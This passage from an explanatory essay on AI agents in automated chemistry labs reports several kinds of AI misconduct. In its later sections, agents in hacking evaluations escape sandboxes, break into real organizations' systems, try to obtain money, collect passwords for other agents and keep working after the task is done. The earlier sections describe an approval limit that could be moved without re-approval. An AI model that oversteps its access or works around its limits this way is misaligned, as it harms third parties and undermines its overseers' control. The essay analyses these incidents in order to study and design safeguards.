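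In its longest stretch without a message from the researcher, 8 hours and 27 minutes, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. The campaign used 20 injections, 16 on unmeasured wells and four on repeats. Including measurements made outside the campaign, 26 of the 28 wells gave usable data. The largest amount of potassium permanganate was clearly the best condition. The best wells of the next three systems made only about 7–8% as much dye and were too close for the agent to rank reliably. Three chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the dye, and a separate analysis in the manufacturer's software also ranked permanganate far ahead.

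### A limit that somebody could move

The researcher approved a limit of 20 injections, then about 20 minutes later asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit to 30. The software had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went into the campaign's record without passing through the approval step. The campaign then used 20 injections, which the old limit would have allowed.

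The researcher made the decision, and Liu and colleagues do not report that the agent asked for it, but they count the episode as a weakness of their design. The checks compared each request with a number in a record and would have enforced a limit of 300 in the same way as one of 30, so the limit was only as fixed as the procedure for changing that number.

The same is true of the flow reactor. Its 96 settings are listed in a file, and a chemist can add a 97th in a minute. The ordinary loop cannot, because none of its 96 outputs edits the file. An agent that runs code on the same computer might be able to edit it, and an agent that talks to the chemist can ask for the change. Suppose the agent may also request ten more runs, and the chemist grants 80% of such requests. A limit of 20 runs then becomes 28 on average, so an agent that plans over the whole campaign has a reason to ask every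 time.

### How the allowance changed the search

The physical campaign covered every well, so it could not show how good the agent's choices were. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the same agent, based on Claude Opus 5, with a simulated instrument that returned the stored measurement for each well the agent picked. They ran 23 campaigns with nine different limits.

| Maximum injections | Campaigns that found the best well | Chance that a random choice includes it |
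|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 of 6 | 4% or 7% |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 of 3 | 29% |
| 12 | 3 of 3 | 43% |
| 28 | 1 of 1 | 100% |

The agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, whereas a random order would reach the best of 28 wells at injection 14.5 on average. Random choice is a weak baseline, though. The plate had a regular layout, with each oxidant in increasing amounts, and Bayesian optimization could have exploited that too. Liu and colleagues did not compare the agent with Bayesian optimization, so their study does not show that a language model chooses better than an ordinary optimizer.

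The agent had 28 injections available and was instructed to use as few as possible, but it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well only at its 21st injection. This happened in a single campaign and may not happen again. If it does, the number of injections allowed affects how the agent searches as well as how long it can continue. The flow reactor's loop searches the same way however many runs remain.

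The study is weak evidence about resource acquisition, because none of the agent's tools could buy anything and the plate had only 28 wells. It shows that a system with broad knowledge can do useful work through a restricted interface. The researchers never had to use the emergency stop, so the campaign did not test it. Their checks controlled only which requests reached the instrument, and people had to judge whether an experiment was chemically hazardous.

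### Checks between a plan and a machine

*Safe-SDL*, a framework published in February 2026, deals mainly with that hazard. It calls the difference between a correctly written command and a safe one the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". For example, a language model can write a syntactically correct program that heats a mixture until it decomposes. *Safe-SDL* reports that current models make significant errors on a laboratory safety test, and it concludes that the surrounding system has to provide the protection.

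The framework begins with operating limits, which are inequalities that the laboratory's temperatures, pressures, positions and stocks must satisfy. A filter then corrects commands as the machines run. Let h be the margin that remains before a limit. The filter allows the margin to shrink only in proportion to its size:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

Suppose the flow reactor must stay below 140 °C, so that h = 140 − T, and let γ be 0.1 per minute. At 100 °C the margin is 40 °C, and the temperature may rise by at most 4 °C a minute. At 130 °C it may rise by only 1 °C a minute. If the agent requests 6 °C a minute at 100 °C, the filter lowers the rate to 4 °C a minute, the nearest permitted value. The temperature can approach 140 °C but never cross it, as long as the software correctly predicts how the heater affects the tube. The filter would not protect against thermal runaway if that prediction left out the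 heat of the reaction. As with any refused setting, the software should report the change to the agent.

The last part of the framework treats each operation like a bank transaction. Before any machine moves, the software records the request, reserves the equipment, simulates the operation and checks the simulated outcome against the limits. It then runs the operation and confirms the result. A failure at any step cancels the transaction, but the software cannot separate two chemicals that have already been mixed.

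People set these limits in advance for hazards they have thought of, whereas an optimizer learns other safety constraints from failed experiments. The limits mainly guard against harmful side effects. An order for a second reactor changes no temperature or pressure, so it would pass every check unless someone had included money among the variables.

Chen and colleagues' survey of agentic laboratories classifies these systems by features such as how far ahead they plan, what they can directly control and how they handle constraints. They conclude that the definition of the actions, constraints and objective often matters more than small differences between algorithms. They would let a language model propose an experiment in a fixed format and leave checking and execution to other tools.

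This fits the Toronto study, where a different model would have been limited to the same 28 wells. But Chen and colleagues drew the lesson from published systems without measuring the effect, and they were mostly concerned with wasted experiments and unreliable results. They also made their comparison with small changes of algorithm, whereas replacing a Gaussian process with a language model is a large change that usually alters which actions the system can take.

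### Laboratories with wider actions

Some laboratories allow a much wider range of actions. AutoDNA, which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in *Nature* in November 2026, uses several language-model agents to search the literature, choose reagents, write code and run instruments. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026) explains that the software presents each instrument to the agents as a service, with a plain-language description of what it can do. In one demonstration, the system used 11,382 hardware operations to store digital data in DNA and read it back correctly.

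AutoDNA still depended on people for its supplies. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people built the laboratory, prepared the reagents, restocked it and dealt with a few equipment failures. The software simulates the agents' code before running it, which can catch an attempt to measure a sample that is not yet in the instrument but would not catch a dangerous experiment that was correctly planned. The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks objected that once people set up an operation on such a system, they are no longer in the loop. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's builders, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated safety plan, including steps that a person must authorize and a way to pause experiments.

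The AI company Anthropic is developing a common standard for agents to operate many kinds of laboratory equipment. Each device's driver lists what the agent can adjust and which safety limits the software will enforce. In one trial, an agent moved a laser, watched the beam through a camera and then wrote a program that aligned the laser with a single command. A driver's limits apply to every step of such a program, but only to that driver's device.

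A different Toronto project comes closer to acquisition. DeepTech深科技's *多伦多大学团队提出“自建实验室”* (2026) describes a proposed laboratory that an AI would help to set up. A scientist would name a research topic, and the AI would work out which tools the laboratory has and which it still lacks. Listing the missing tools falls short of buying them, but a person who trusts the list may go on to do so.

These groups describe ordinary failures. Researchers at the drug company Genentech had to explain to the model that foam in the samples, not a software bug, was causing errors. In *Labference* (2026), a test of laboratory robots, a system controlled by a GPT model chose the right weight for a balance in all ten trials but completed only eight, partly because it dropped things. Mistakes like these can spoil samples or break glass even when the agent seeks nothing beyond its task.

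### Narrow tasks and open systems

The clearest examples of agents obtaining things that nobody gave them come from outside the laboratory. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking a test of hacking ability, with some of their usual safeguards off, and were looking for its answers. OpenAI described them as going to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal".

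Anthropic then searched the records from 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, models had entered the real systems of three organizations. Their task was to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic later found a fourth incident in records that the first search had missed.

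In one of the six runs, the model needed an online account and tried several ways of getting money to pay for part of the registration. All of them failed, and it then found and used a free alternative. Getting money was not part of its objective, but the model tried because money would help with the next step. Instrumental convergence predicts this pattern, which appeared here on a small scale.

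Unlike the endless goal in the paperclip argument, each of these tasks required a single answer, which the agent either found or did not. The agents still gained access to other people's computers once they had the means and knew enough to see how it would help. A laboratory should therefore not rely on a modest objective to restrain an agent with open-ended tools.

A later statement, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds that many agents kept working after they had the right answer, in some cases for days. They did so because they wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. The extra work did not improve their scores. The agent with the 90% yield target had a similar reason to keep checking.

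Impossible tasks made the incident worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 test problems, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems that the agents discussed with one another. If the flow reactor's loop has a target that none of its 96 conditions can reach, it uses up its 20 runs and stops, but an agent with network access may look for another way to produce the target number. OpenAI now trains its models to report a broken or impossible task, or to stop safely. A laboratory could do something similar by accepting "no condition reaches the target" as a successful result.

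### What the agents were after

The agents' behavior is harder to explain. Anthropic saw no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. Much of the time, the models took the real systems to be part of the exercise, as their instructions implied. When signs to the contrary appeared, the oldest of the three models recognized that its target was real and continued. Another noticed the signs but convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into this difference, because the models faced different scenarios that were not designed for comparison.

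OpenAI names four causes: cheating to earn a higher score, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Some agents stopped reasoning about their own problems and began to collect access and passwords that might be useful to the group. They may have expected this to help with their own tasks eventually. They may also have been following a habit from training, since attempts to get around the rules became more common during one training run and sometimes earned reward. Or they may have gone along with the messages they read, although other agents read the same messages and refused to take part.

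Kenton and colleagues' test for whether a system values something for its own sake could help to separate these explanations. Researchers would make further access useless for raising the agent's score, let the agent learn this, and see whether it still tried to get more. The real incident does not settle the question, because the agents that continued after there was nothing left to gain believed that there still was. Their written reasoning helps, but it may not fully explain why they continued.

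OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during this test could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. The model's weights were the same, so its tendency to acquire access does not depend on the model alone. OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

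Both companies had also told their models to break into computers, so taking control of one more machine was close to the assigned task. Taking over a neighboring reactor is much further from the task of an agent told to raise a yield, and these incidents give no basis for estimating how often such an agent would do it.
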